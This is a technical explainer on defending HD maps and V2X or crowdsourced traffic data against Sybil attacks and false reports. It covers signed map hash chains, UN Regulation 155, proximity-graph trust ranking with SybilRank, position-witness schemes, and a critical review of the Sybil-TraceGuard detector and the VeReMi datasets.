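The penalty should also depend on the cause. 5GAA's *Misbehaviour Detection for V2X* (2024) proposes matching the response to the severity of the misbehaviour, with options such as software updates and control over certificates. A car with a faulty satellite receiver probably needs repair, while one that repeatedly poses as many vehicles should lose its certificates. A map company could make the same distinction, since a badly calibrated camera may produce wrong lane positions for months without anyone intending harm.

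### Protecting the map on its way to the car

Signatures are more effective in the other direction, when the provider sends a map to its customers' cars. The provider can sign the map with a private key, and the car can check the signature against a certificate that leads back to an authority it already trusts. A valid signature shows that the map came from the provider and that nobody changed it on the way.

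The hash chain that Deng and colleagues suggest lets the car check a large map piece by piece with only one signature, because the hash of a fragment changes if anyone alters the fragment:

1. The provider splits the map into fragments and calculates the hash of the last one.
2. It attaches this hash to the fragment before, calculates the hash of the two together, and continues in the same way back to the first fragment.
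3. It signs the hash of the first fragment.

For n fragments F₁ to Fₙ, the last hash is hₙ = H(Fₙ), each earlier one is hᵢ = H(Fᵢ, hᵢ₊₁), and the provider signs only h₁. The car checks the signature, then uses each fragment to verify the next. If someone moves a lane border in fragment 40, its hash no longer matches the value in fragment 39, and the car can reject that fragment before downloading the rest.

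A simple chain requires the car to check the fragments in order, even if it needs only the roads along its route. If the hashes are arranged in a tree, the car can check one fragment using a handful of hashes. The car also needs to check the version number and date, since an old map still has a valid signature. Deng and colleagues also suggest a secret key shared between supplier and vehicle. If a whole fleet used the same key, anyone who extracted it from one car could produce maps that the others would accept. Public-key signatures avoid this risk because the cars don't hold the signing key.

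As with the widened lane in the Autoware experiment, none of this helps if the company accepted the false entry before signing the map.

### What UN Regulation No. 155 requires

UN Regulation No. 155 requires carmakers to manage cybersecurity risks over a vehicle's life. In the European Union it has applied to all new vehicles since July 2024. Its Annex 5 lists threats that carmakers must consider and pairs them with mitigations.

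The annex names Sybil attacks as a way to make it seem that there are many vehicles on the road. Its mitigation is to store cryptographic keys securely, for example in a hardware security module. For messages from an impersonator and for malicious V2X messages, the annex requires the vehicle to verify authenticity and integrity.

These measures are reasonable against outsiders but don't go far enough against insiders. Secure key storage stops an attacker from copying one car's certificates to another device, but the car itself can still use several at once, as both credential systems allow. A false message from an authorised car also passes authenticity and integrity checks. A carmaker that took only the measures named for these threats would still need misbehaviour detection.

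But the regulation is broader than this annex. 5GAA notes that manufacturers must also detect and respond to security incidents, which could reasonably include false V2X messages. A map company that isn't a carmaker is mostly affected indirectly, through the manufacturers that buy its maps.

### Deployment and standards in 2026

Some cars on the road have V2X, but there is no worldwide fleet that a map company could rely on. Volkswagen has fitted it to production cars in Europe since the eighth-generation Golf of 2019. In 2016, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed requiring it in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023.

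Europe's certificate system is partly in operation. *Operation of Public Key Infrastructures*, a September 2025 report for the Conference of European Directors of Roads (CEDR), draws on interviews in countries at different stages of deployment and says that road authorities still need guidance on setting up the system. It describes three service levels. The lowest, for tests and pilots, requires only a self-declaration. The middle level allows operational use with some exceptions to the rules, and the highest requires full compliance. A pilot certificate therefore offers less assurance than one from the highest level, and a map company that accepted both should probably treat them differently.

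The industry is also working on rules for larger deployments. 5GAA's *Credential management supporting V2X commercial deployments* (2025) covers subjects such as the permitted uses of certificates and the limits of responsibility.

The standard for misbehaviour reporting is more developed than the service itself. ETSI published its first reporting specification in January 2023, interoperability tests that November, and a revised specification in January 2026. The revision defines what a report must contain and how a car delivers it, but not how the misbehaviour authority should investigate. According to the revision, the European certificate policy has deferred its requirements for the reporting system to a future release.

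The 2026 standard has specific report formats for vehicles' routine status messages and for hazard warnings, but none for changes to an HD map. A car would therefore have a standard way to report a false hazard warning it received over V2X, but it would have to report a false lane in its downloaded map through whatever channel the map company provides.

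## Detecting fake drivers from records of physical meetings

Counting certificates or accounts doesn't reveal how many cars sent a set of reports. Wang and colleagues, the Santa Barbara team that put 1,000 simulated drivers on Waze, proposed checking whether drivers physically pass one another, which software can't do. If phones that pass each other confirm the meeting by short-range radio, a genuine driver gradually builds up a record of meetings with other genuine drivers. A simulated driver can record meetings only with other simulated drivers and any real phones the attacker owns.

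The method doesn't verify anyone's position. It only limits how many fake drivers one attacker can maintain.

### The radio check

The check uses the phones' Wi-Fi:

1. The server sees from the reported positions that two phones should be close together. It tells one of them to start a Wi-Fi hotspot under a random name that the server has just made up.
2. The other phone scans for hotspots and sends the name back to the server.
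3. If the name is right, the server records a meeting.

Because the name changes each time, nobody can guess it or use it to recognise the phone's owner.

The team tested this with two Android phones in two cars. When the cars were parked, the check always worked at distances below 80 metres and always failed at 160. In highway traffic at about 105 km/h, it worked 98% of the time below 80 metres and less than 10% of the time beyond 140.

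The cars on the highway were probably travelling in the same direction, since the researchers could vary the gap between them. Oncoming cars meet much more briefly. At 105 km/h each, they are within 80 metres of each other for only about 2.7 seconds. A Wi-Fi scan takes one or two seconds, so the server would have to start the check before the cars met. But the server doesn't need to catch every meeting. Wang and colleagues suggest that a confirmed meeting could stay valid for months, which would also save battery power.

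### How SybilRank spreads trust

The server stores the meetings as a proximity graph. Each phone is a node, and an edge joins any two phones that have met. The edge's weight is the number of times they have met. Fake drivers can have any number of edges among themselves, because the attacker can simulate those meetings, but few edges connect them to genuine drivers.

To find such groups, the team adapted SybilRank, an algorithm for social networks that Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues introduced in *Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012). Its creators had tried it on Tuenti, a Spanish social network with 11 million users. Almost all of the 50,000 accounts that SybilRank rated most suspicious were fake, as were about 90% of the 200,000 most suspicious. Only about 5% of the accounts that Tuenti inspected after user complaints were fake.

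The algorithm should work better with meetings than with friendships. Wang and colleagues point out that people on social networks accept friend requests from fake accounts with attractive photos, whereas the radio check runs in the background, with no person for an attacker to persuade.

SybilRank starts by giving trust to a few nodes that the company knows are genuine. For Waze, these would be public Wi-Fi access points in places like hotels and cafés. A phone gets an edge to an access point when it contacts Waze through that access point and reports a matching position.

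The trust then spreads in steps. At each step, every node passes all its trust to its neighbours, in proportion to the weights of the edges. If w(u,v) is the number of meetings between u and v, and W(u) is the total number of meetings u has had with anyone, the trust of node v after step i is

Tᵢ(v) = Σ Tᵢ₋₁(u) × w(u,v) / W(u),

where the sum covers all of v's neighbours u. After a small number of steps, k, the algorithm stops and gives each node the score

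S(v) = Tₖ(v) / W(v).

A low score is suspicious. Dividing by W(v) prevents the ranking from simply favouring people who drive a lot.

The algorithm has to stop early because, if it ran long enough, each node's trust would be proportional to its total meetings, and dividing by that total would give every node the same score. Cao and colleagues therefore use a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the network's size.

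### An example with six nodes

Suppose A is a hotel's Wi-Fi, B is a regular driver and C is an occasional one. D is the attacker's real phone, and E and F are fake drivers that exist only as software. The recorded meetings are:

- A and B: 8
- A and C: 2
- B and C: 2
- C and D: 1
- D and E: 2
- D and F: 2
- E and F: 8

Only one meeting, between C and the attacker's phone, links the two groups. The company puts 100 units of trust on the hotel and runs three steps.

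| Node | Total meetings | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (hotel Wi-Fi) | 10 | 100 | 0 | 72 | 12.8 | 1.28 |
| B (regular driver) | 10 | 0 | 80 | 8 | 64 | 6.40 |
| C (occasional driver) | 5 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 16.8 | 3.36 |
| D (attacker's phone) | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.64 |
| E (fake) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |
| F (fake) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.6 | 0.16 |

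In step 1, the hotel passes 8/10 of its 100 units of trust to B and 2/10 to C. In step 2, C passes a fifth of its 20 units to the attacker's phone, because one of its five meetings was with that phone. The fake group ends up with 6.4 of the 100 units, although it has half of the recorded meetings.

Both genuine drivers score well above the attacker's phone and the two fakes. The division also helps C, who has about a quarter of B's trust but just over half of B's score. The hotel's score is low because trust passes back and forth between it and B, but the company doesn't need to rank the hotel. If the steps continued indefinitely, all six scores would approach 2.

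The two groups have the same structure, so if the company had mistakenly trusted E at the start, the fake drivers would have ranked highest. The method therefore depends on choosing genuine drivers as starting points.

Cao and colleagues proved a limit on how many fake users can outrank genuine ones. If the links between fake and genuine users are random and the genuine users are well connected, the limit is proportional to the number of those links multiplied by the logarithm of the network's size. An attacker therefore can't get many more fakes past the ranking just by creating more of them with the same number of links to genuine users.

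### What the simulation found

Wang and colleagues simulated 10,000 genuine users, 1,000 fakes and 10 trusted nodes, and repeated each experiment 50 times. They measured the algorithm's performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen genuine user. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

When all the fake drivers were connected to genuine users through one real device, the AUC stayed above 0.983, even if that device had tens of thousands of meetings. Smaller groups of fake drivers were harder to detect, with an AUC of 0.99 for a group of 100, 0.95 for 50 and 0.90 for 20.

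These figures are less useful than they sound for a company that has to decide whom to exclude. An AUC of 0.90 means that, on average, 10% of genuine users look more suspicious than a fake does. If there are 10,000 genuine users and 20 fakes, that is 1,000 genuine users. The ranking is therefore much better suited to giving suspicious users' reports less weight than to banning accounts automatically. Cao and colleagues likewise designed SybilRank to help human inspectors decide which accounts to check first.

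Detection gets worse as the attacker uses more real devices to connect the fake drivers, and with enough devices it is no better than chance. But the defence still makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to buy those devices and take them out among real drivers.

The price of each identity is then closer to that of a phone than that of a car. The 99 phones in Simon Weckert's handcart could have recorded real meetings with passing drivers, so a proximity graph probably wouldn't have excluded them.

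The result doesn't seem to depend much on using SybilRank. A newer algorithm, SybilSCAR, also had an AUC above 0.9 when the fakes used one real device, although it needs some known fakes to start from.

The simulated meetings are a bigger weakness. Wang and colleagues found no large enough public dataset on individual drivers, and they thought collecting the data from Waze would raise privacy problems. So they gave each user a probability of meeting others, high for a few people and low for most, and generated meetings from those probabilities. They say the results for Waze's real users might differ.

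As described, their model does not include geography. Real drivers mostly meet people from their own area, so a remote town with few outside links can look like a group of fakes. The remedy is to put trusted nodes in every region. Cao and colleagues did something similar for Tuenti. They used software to find communities, then inspected about 100 users across them to choose the trusted starting nodes.

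### Real meetings, simulated attackers

*ProLoc* (De Viti, Ingo and colleagues, 2024) tested a similar defence on data from real meetings. The aim was to check whether people who report news events from their phones were really nearby. The data came from 850 phones that students at a Danish university carried between 2013 and 2016. The phones recorded 40.8 million Bluetooth signals from each other.

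All the phones were genuine, so the researchers simulated the attack. They assumed that an attacker controlled up to eight of the phones and had created a fake copy of every phone in the data, with the same pattern of meetings. As in the six-node example, the fake network looked just like the real one, and only the trusted phones made it possible to tell them apart.

The method caught at least 99.8% of these copies when the attacker controlled up to four phones, and 95.7% with eight. It also mistook about 7% of the genuine phones for fakes, whatever the attack. At that rate, a map company with a million contributors would wrongly distrust about 70,000 of them. This might be acceptable if the company only gave their reports less weight, but not if it closed their accounts.

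Unlike the basic graph, ProLoc also deals with the problem of one real phone posing as several to the people around it. If a phone hears k devices within about eight minutes, ProLoc gives each of them a weight of 1/k³. Ten devices heard together therefore have a combined weight one hundredth that of a device heard alone. De Viti and colleagues estimate that this limits an attacker to about ten undetected fakes per real phone. The rule might suit road traffic less well, because it would also give very little weight to meetings between genuine cars in a jam.

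ProLoc can also estimate where a phone was from the places where witnesses met it shortly before or after the time in question, and how far it could have travelled between those meetings and that time. In a simulation of Copenhagen with 20% of people taking part, it could typically place a phone within 75 metres using one witness and within 500 metres using five. This would expose a supposed driver who was in another city, but even 75 metres is far too coarse to identify a lane.

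The defence assumes that the attacker doesn't know in advance where a false location will be useful. This is reasonable for breaking news but not for maps, where an attacker who wants to falsify a particular lane chooses the location. De Viti and colleagues leave planned attacks to future work. The attacker would still be limited to a few fake drivers per real phone, but that might be enough on a quiet road where the company receives hardly any other reports.

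### Newcomers, quiet roads and privacy

A new user has no recorded meetings and therefore no trust, just like an isolated fake driver. Wang and colleagues suggest giving newcomers' reports less weight until they have made some connections, which might take only one trip. This delay would matter little to a map company, which usually waits for several reports anyway. The researchers also propose giving less weight to reports from people who never let the app use Wi-Fi, for whom the problem would last longer.

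A meeting can produce an edge only if both drivers take part, so if 20% of drivers participate and are spread evenly, only 4% of chance meetings can be used. That would probably be enough for a service as popular as Waze, but a small map company would collect meetings slowly, especially in the countryside.

A driver whose record shows hundreds of meetings in town is still a credible contributor on an empty mountain pass at night. But the record shows only that the phone is real, not that it was on the pass or that the lane there has been repainted.

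The graph also reveals who has been near whom. De Viti and colleagues argue that this tells a company little new if it already collects everyone's location, which is a fair argument in Waze's case. But the graph is poorly suited to V2X because it needs one lasting identity for each car, and pseudonym certificates are designed to prevent that.

Wang and colleagues told Waze about the proposal but don't report that Waze adopted it.

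### Witnesses for a car's position

Several V2X schemes try to prove where a car was, which is closer to what a map company needs to know. In *Vouch* (Boeira, Asplund and Barcellos, 2018), a 5G roadside unit (fixed radio equipment beside the road) measures a car's position and signs a statement of it. The car sends this statement with its own messages, and the receivers check whether its later positions are plausible.

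On roads without such equipment, nearby cars can confirm a car's position. *Decentralized proof of location in vehicular Ad Hoc networks* (Boeira, Asplund and Barcellos, 2019) describes Vouch+, in which a car can locate a nearby car with its camera or laser scanner and sign a statement of that car's position. This is stronger evidence than a radio meeting, since a laser scanner should be able to distinguish a handcart full of phones from a group of 99 cars.

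The researchers used a simulated day of traffic in Cologne to see how often a car would have a witness. They assumed that cars could locate each other at distances of up to 50 or 100 metres. Between 70% and 90% of cars had a possible witness during rush hour, and roughly 50% to 80% did at other times. These figures apply only if every car takes part and nothing blocks the view. The share would presumably be much lower on country roads.

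They also simulated attacks on a platoon, a line of eight cars that drive close together and adjust their speed based on each other's messages. The attacker inserted false vehicles into the line and then misreported their positions to cause a crash. With Vouch+, the genuine cars always left the platoon in time. The check often flagged correct messages as false, but no car left by mistake, because the cars reacted only after going some time without a plausible message. A map company could likewise wait for repeated failures before ignoring a contributor.

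But Vouch+ assumes that the witness is honest. The car receiving the statement must be able to observe the witness directly, which rules out a witness that exists only as software, but a real car can still lie for another. A proximity graph wouldn't solve this either, because it only measures whether a witness is real.

In *Detecting Sybil Attacks using Proofs of Work and Location in VANETs* (Baza, Nabil and colleagues, 2019), a car collects a signed, time-stamped tag from each roadside unit it passes, and the sequence of tags serves as its anonymous identity. Several units must contribute to the signature, so an attacker who breaks into one can't invent journeys. A car's fake identities all have to travel with it, so their journeys overlap, and the server treats overlapping journeys as one vehicle.

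Between units, the car must also solve a computing puzzle for each identity it claims. This makes it hard for one car to keep many journeys going at once, but the puzzle has to be easy enough for honest cars to solve. An honest car that solves each puzzle 99% of the time has about a 10% chance of failing at least one of ten puzzles. In a simulation with about 160 vehicles in Nashville, the scheme's detection rate was up to 50% higher than that of Footprint, an earlier method that compares journeys without puzzles.

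*A Robust Framework for Sybil Attack Detection in Vehicular Ad Hoc Networks* (2026) compares journeys using satellite positions, so its method needs neither roadside units nor neighbouring cars. The paper reports detecting 99% of fake vehicles in sparse areas, where schemes that need witnesses are weakest. However, the method depends on devices reporting their true positions, and the fake drivers on Waze reported false ones.

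## Detecting Sybil vehicles from their broadcasts: Sybil-TraceGuard and its predecessors

Some detectors use only the messages that V2X cars already broadcast about their own movement, so they need no record of meetings and no lasting identity. A car that poses as many cars has to invent positions and speeds for all of them and send all their messages itself, and the detectors look for signs of this.

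Xu, Zhang and colleagues at the University of Macau published one of the newest detectors, *Sybil-TraceGuard*, in September 2026. They explain that blocking a fake vehicle achieves little if the attacker can switch to another pseudonym, so their detector also tries to find the real car behind the fakes. In their main tests, it identified 95% to 100% of attacking cars and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.2% of normal vehicles. These results are very good, but they come from simulated traffic in one small part of Luxembourg.

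### Messages and attacks

The detector's input is the Basic Safety Message, the American standard message in which a car reports its position, speed, acceleration and heading. Each message also carries a timestamp and the car's current pseudonym. The attacker is an insider with valid certificates and full control over what the car sends.

Xu and colleagues tested four attacks, each with a different purpose:

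- **False congestion** makes other vehicles believe there is a traffic jam.
- **Random flooding** uses up radio capacity and receivers' computing power with meaningless data.
- **Disruptive flooding** does the same with data that resembles normal traffic.
- **Replay** repeats old messages to confuse vehicles that are tracking their neighbours.

Of the four attacks, false congestion is the most similar to the fake traffic jams on Waze. None of them involves a false report about a lane or a sign, because a Basic Safety Message describes only the vehicle that sends it.

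### Screening the messages

The first stage checks whether each message is consistent with the one before it. Suppose a car reports a speed of 20 metres per second, and a second later reports a position only 12 metres further on. It should have moved about 20 metres, so the position is off by about 8 metres. If the second message still reports 20 metres per second, that speed also disagrees with the 12 metres per second that the positions imply. A third check compares the direction of movement with the reported heading.

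Honest cars fail such checks too, for example when they brake for a traffic light between two messages, so the detector doesn't treat one mismatch as proof. It groups messages with similar values into clusters and gradually gives old messages less weight so that the clusters keep up with changing traffic. It then uses a set of labelled messages to identify the clusters that contain mostly attacks, and passes new messages that fall into those clusters to the second stage.

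### A graph that changes with the traffic

The second stage builds a graph in which each node is a pseudonym. An edge joins two pseudonyms if one received the other's message or if their reported positions are close. The edge's strength is 1/(d + 1), where d is the distance in metres, so it is 0.2 for vehicles 4 metres apart and 0.01 for vehicles 99 metres apart. Unlike the recorded meetings between phones, these edges change as vehicles move and switch pseudonyms.

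Some of each node's features describe motion, such as how much the speed fluctuates. Others describe communication: how often the sender transmits, how long its identity has existed, and how many pseudonyms claim the same position at the same moment. The researchers keep only the features whose values differ clearly between normal vehicles, attackers and fakes in the labelled training data.

A graph neural network then lets each node take in information from its neighbours. Suppose a pseudonym sends one message per second and has three neighbours that send 10, 1 and 1. If the network gives these neighbours weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the node receives

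0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 7.3.

The features of an otherwise ordinary pseudonym now indicate that it is next to an unusually busy transmitter. The real network combines many features this way, using learned weights that depend on both vehicles' features and the distance between them.

Two further networks examine how each node changes over a window of several seconds, one for short-term changes and one for longer patterns. They help because a fake vehicle can look plausible in a single snapshot but behave oddly over five seconds. When Xu and colleagues removed them, the main score for random flooding fell from 97.0% to 69.9%, and the scores fell by 18 percentage points for false congestion and 28 for disruptive flooding.

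### Learning from few labels

Labelling V2X messages is expensive because somebody has to establish which vehicles were real. Sybil-TraceGuard uses a method called Mean Teacher, which also learns from unlabelled messages. It trains two copies of the classifier:

1. The student learns from the labelled examples in the usual way, with extra weight on rare and difficult ones.
2. The teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. After each step, the new teacher is α times the old teacher plus (1 − α) times the student, where α is between 0 and 1.
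3. For an unlabelled example, the student sees a damaged version, with some edges and features missing. It has to match the teacher's answer for the undamaged version, but only if the teacher is confident.

The student thus learns to give the same answer when some of the evidence is missing. The teacher is often wrong early in training, so its influence starts small. At step k of a K-step ramp, the weight on agreeing with the teacher is exp(−5(1 − k/K)²) times its maximum. It rises from 0.7% of the maximum at the start to 29% halfway and 100% at the end.

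The method needed labels for only a small share of the messages. For false congestion, the main score fell only from 95.3% to 94.1% when the unlabelled share rose from 60% to 95%. But 5% of that dataset's training messages is still about 12,000, and the simulator generated their labels automatically. A road authority would have to catch real attackers or stage attacks to get comparable examples.

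### From the fakes to the sender

The classifier finally labels each pseudonym as a normal vehicle, a source attacker (the real car) or a Sybil (a fake). In the paper's worked example of disruptive flooding, the source and its first fake look unremarkable in a single frame. After five seconds of messages, the system links seven short-lived fakes to the same real car.

The aim is to find the responsible on-board radio unit without revealing the driver's name. An authority would still have to revoke the car's certificates.

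That example is the only evidence that the system links fakes to the right car. The main scores measure whether it assigns each pseudonym the correct label out of the three. Correct labels are enough when there is one attacker in the area, since every fake must belong to that car. But with two attackers, the system could label every pseudonym correctly and still attribute the fakes to the wrong attacker. Xu and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

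### The VeReMi data

Xu and colleagues used the 2020 extension of VeReMi, a public dataset of simulated V2X messages. Before the original dataset, researchers tested detectors on their own simulations and rarely released the data or code, which made results hard to compare. *VeReMi* (van der Heijden, Lukaseder and Kargl, 2018), from Ulm University in Germany, gave them a common test.

The first release contained 225 simulations of traffic in Luxembourg, each 100 seconds long. They covered light, medium and heavy traffic, with between 10% and 30% of vehicles attacking. In all five types of attack, a real car gave a false position, and none was a Sybil attack. All attackers in a simulation used the same type of attack.

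The first results suggested that detectors should combine several kinds of evidence. Van der Heijden and colleagues tried four simple checks, and each worked on some attacks and failed on others. One check compared a car's reported speed with its change of position. It couldn't detect an attacker that shifted its reported position by a constant amount, because the false path had the same shape as the true one.

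The 2020 extension added Sybil attacks and errors in the cars' sensors. A combined version, *VeReMi_Extension*, has 3,194,808 records, but *MistralBSM* (2024) notes that the simulated area is 1.61 square kilometres, with a peak of 67.4 vehicles per square kilometre, which works out to only about 110 vehicles at once. The simulations cover two hours in the morning and two in the afternoon.

Attackers are also far more common in the data than they presumably would be on a real road. In the extension, 30% of vehicles misbehave in every attack simulation, according to *Knowledge Transfer for Collaborative Misbehavior Detection in Untrusted Vehicular Environments* (2024). This gives researchers plenty of examples to train on.

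A third release, VeReMi NextGen, appeared in 2026. Its page lists city and motorway traffic, several driver types, and fixed training and test sets. The fixed sets should make comparisons fairer, since researchers can no longer pick the data that suits their method. All three releases are simulated, as is *MisbehaviorX*, a 2024 alternative that uses the Boston road network.

### Precision, recall and rare attacks

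Three measures show how useful a detector's alarms are:

- **Recall** is the share of attackers that the detector catches.
- **The false-positive rate** is the share of honest vehicles that it wrongly accuses.
- **Precision** is the share of accused vehicles that really are attackers.

Precision depends heavily on how common attackers are. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and it checks 100,000 vehicles:

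| | 30% are attackers | 0.1% are attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 30,000 | 100 |
| Attackers caught | 28,500 | 95 |
| Honest vehicles accused | 700 | 999 |
| Recall | 95% | 95% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1% |
| Precision | 97.6% | 8.7% |

The detector is equally good in both columns. But when attackers are rare, more than 90% of the vehicles it flags are honest, because there are so many honest vehicles that it can misclassify.

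Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this problem. If 0.1% of vehicles are attackers, a detector that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. Many papers therefore report the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

It is 96% in the first column and 16% in the second. A high F1 score on VeReMi is therefore a poor predictor of the score on a road with few attackers. Recall and the false-positive rate carry over more easily if the vehicles behave similarly.

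### How well Sybil-TraceGuard did

Xu and colleagues trained and tested the system on ten minutes of morning traffic along a 1.5-kilometre stretch of the Route d'Esch. They used the first 70% of the data for training, the next 15% for choosing settings and the last 15% for testing.

In the table, macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for normal vehicles, source attackers and fakes. It gives the three groups equal weight even though they differ in size. The results are for training data with 80% of the labels removed.

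| Attack | Screening F1 | Macro-F1 | Source attackers found | Normal vehicles accused | Best rival's macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False congestion | 95.6% | 94.9% | 96.9% | 0.16% | 93.7% |
| Random flooding | 98.6% | 97.0% | 95.5% | 0.07% | 96.7% |
| Disruptive flooding | 96.6% | 99.0% | 99.2% | 0.17% | 97.1% |
| Replay | 97.2% | 98.9% | 100% | 0.19% | 98.2% |

Sybil-TraceGuard beats the best rival by only 0.3 to 1.8 percentage points in macro-F1. It improves mainly on finding the source attackers while accusing few honest vehicles. For false congestion, the best rival found only 76% of source attackers. Another neural network found 97% but wrongly accused 18.5% of normal vehicles, which would make it useless in practice.

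The baselines included decision-tree methods, ordinary neural networks and other graph networks. Xu and colleagues rebuilt most of them and gave them the same features, so the tracing comparison is reasonably fair.

The comparison for the screening stage is weaker. The paper says that this stage sets new benchmarks for all four attacks, but its table shows another method with a higher F1 score for every attack except replay. Some of the other methods' figures are doubtful. For disruptive flooding, one method is listed with an F1 score of 99.3% and an accuracy of 79.5%, which is impossible if both come from the same binary classification test. The paper also calls the screening "label-independent", although the screening uses labels to decide which clusters are suspicious.

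Even a false-accusation rate as low as 0.16% matters when attackers are rare. Among 100,000 vehicles with 100 attackers, the system would find about 97 attackers and accuse about 160 honest vehicles. The rate applies to each classification, and the system can reclassify a car every few seconds. If it checked an honest car every five seconds for an hour and the errors were independent, the car would have a 68% chance of being falsely accused at least once. The errors probably aren't independent, since a few cars with poor sensors may cause most of them, but the drivers of those cars would then be accused repeatedly.

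Xu and colleagues give a formula for how the computation grows, but no running time in seconds. One step compares every pair of suspicious pseudonyms, so doubling their number quadruples the work in that step. The screening stage should keep that number low in normal traffic, but a Sybil attack would increase it. The team ran its experiments on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card that a car or roadside unit might not match.

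Speed is critical for collision warnings. Medam (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles*, derives a limit of about 100 milliseconds from the rate at which cars send safety messages. A map company could take hours, so the missing figure matters much less for map updates.

### Traffic counts as evidence

Earlier detectors relied on different kinds of evidence, some of it harder to fake than anything in a message. *Malicious attack detection based on traffic-flow information fusion* (Chen, Lai and colleagues, 2022) compared messages with counts from induction loops, which are sensors under the road surface that count passing vehicles. If 40 vehicles claim to be on a road but the loop has counted 25, some of the 40 are probably fake.

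A roadside unit collects a minute of messages from each road and calculates 19 features, including the number of vehicles, their average speed and the number of points where they are unusually close together. A decision-tree method then classifies the road as under attack or not. The method doesn't rely on nearby vehicles as honest witnesses, so it can work even if most vehicles are attackers.

For false congestion with 10% of vehicles attacking, adding the loop data raised precision from 79% to 83% and recall from 69% to 72%, so the detector still missed more than a quarter of the attacks. Its accuracy was 93.7%, but the three figures together imply that only about 15% of the road-minutes it judged were under attack, so a detector that never raised an alarm would have been about 85% accurate.

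Recall was higher for random flooding, at 85% to 90%. The method performed worst on replay attacks with few attackers, because replayed messages describe realistic journeys and involve fewer fake vehicles.

The loop counts also contain errors. Cars that join a road partway along, from a car park, never cross the loop at its start, so they look like fakes. The method also identifies only the road under attack, not which vehicles are fake or who is sending their messages. Even so, a map company could find it useful. If the loops counted ten cars on a road last night and the company received 50 reports from that road, it would have reason to check them.

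### Behaviour and missing connections

*A Sybil Attack Traceability Detection Scheme Adapted to Vehicle Pseudonym Change Strategy* (2025) describes a closer predecessor of Sybil-TraceGuard. The scheme combines driving behaviour with a graph of vehicles in time, space and communication.

The behavioural features include distance travelled, changes in speed, sharp turns and gaps in a vehicle's messages. They detected fake vehicles with a precision above 95% from only two messages per vehicle. But they were poor at finding the source, because an attacker's own car drives much like any other.

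The graph helps because a fake vehicle has no radio of its own, so it can't accurately report which messages it has received. The real attacker also doesn't receive messages from its own fakes. This leaves unusual gaps in the graph around both the fakes and the attacker. Adding the graph to the behavioural features increased the share of attackers found by more than 22% on average, to 92.7%.

The researchers tested the scheme only on false congestion. It found 95% of attackers with one minute of collected data but only 78% with five minutes, and the paper doesn't explain the drop.

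An older method by Zhang, Lai and others from 2023, which uses no machine learning, showed the opposite pattern. It found about 98% of attackers regardless of how much data it had, but only 35% of the vehicles it flagged were attackers when it had 20 seconds of data, compared with 97% when it had five minutes. The newer scheme is the better choice for urgent warnings. A five-minute delay hardly matters for a map update, and with that much data the older method did better in these tests.

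### Evidence from radio signals

A radio signal can show where a message came from, even if the message claims a false position. If ten vehicles are supposedly spread along a street but their signals all vary in strength in the same way, they probably share one transmitter. *Sybil Attack-Resistant Blockchain-Based Proof-of-Location Mechanism with Privacy Protection in VANET* describes an earlier scheme by Benadla and colleagues that uses signal strength to estimate each vehicle's distance from a roadside receiver. The scheme flags two vehicles when they seem closer together than two real cars could be, then compares their routes using position tags from the receivers they pass.

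Signal strength gives only a rough estimate of distance because buildings and other vehicles weaken and reflect the signal. The method also requires a nearby receiver, so a map company that gets its reports over the mobile network would have no signal strength measurements unless a roadside unit supplied them.

*Sybil Attacks Detection and Traceability Mechanism Based on Beacon Packets* (Zhu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives roadside units a more active role. The units send instructions to randomly chosen vehicles and use the vehicles' routine broadcasts to trace the attacker. Attackers should find this harder to prepare for than a fixed check, but it requires roadside equipment and cars that follow its instructions.

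### When fakes drive normally

A detector that looks for strange driving will fail if the fake vehicles drive normally. Luo, Liu and Zhu (2021) therefore assumed in *Credibility Enhanced Temporal Graph Convolutional Network Based Sybil Attack Detection* that fake vehicles would move just like genuine ones. Their graph uses vehicles' reports about which neighbours they can detect. Each vehicle builds up a credibility score, which one roadside server passes to the next.

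The approach protects privacy well, since vehicles don't have to report their positions. But like the free-space comparison, it can misidentify which vehicles are lying if fakes outnumber the genuine cars nearby. The researchers also assumed that honest vehicles detect and report all their neighbours perfectly, which real sensors and radios won't do.

Disruptive flooding and replay partly test Sybil-TraceGuard on this point because both imitate normal movement. Speed, heading and the consistency checks became largely useless for telling the two attacks and normal traffic apart. The system still scored about 99%, mainly because of communication features such as how often an identity sends messages and how long it has existed.

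These features make me doubt that the result would hold on the road. One counts the pseudonyms that share an identifier, but in a real V2X system no such identifier should survive a change of pseudonym. Xu and colleagues say they used the simulator's true sender identities only to create the labels, but they don't explain where this other identifier would come from in a real car. If it links pseudonyms that a receiver can't link, the test gave the detector part of the answer. Repeating the test without the features that depend on this identifier would show whether the result depends on it too.

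### A new road, a new hour and a new attack

Xu and colleagues also tested the trained system in two unfamiliar settings. It detected 94.1% of source attackers on other stretches of road nearby, and 95.3% on the original road in the afternoon, when there was less traffic. It wrongly flagged at most 0.15% of normal vehicles in either setting. A competing decision-tree method detected only 24% of attackers in the afternoon.

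The paper reports that macro-F1 dropped by 0.82 points on the new roads, but the score fell from 94.91% to 93.09%, a drop of 1.82 points. Two of the rival methods lost less than a point. Sybil-TraceGuard still had the highest score and found far more attackers than those two, so the mistake affects only the claim that it was the most stable.

These are modest changes of setting, since both use the same simulator and the same part of the city. They don't show how well the system would work with motorway traffic, real radio interference or another country's drivers. Xu and colleagues leave tests on real V2X messages to future work.

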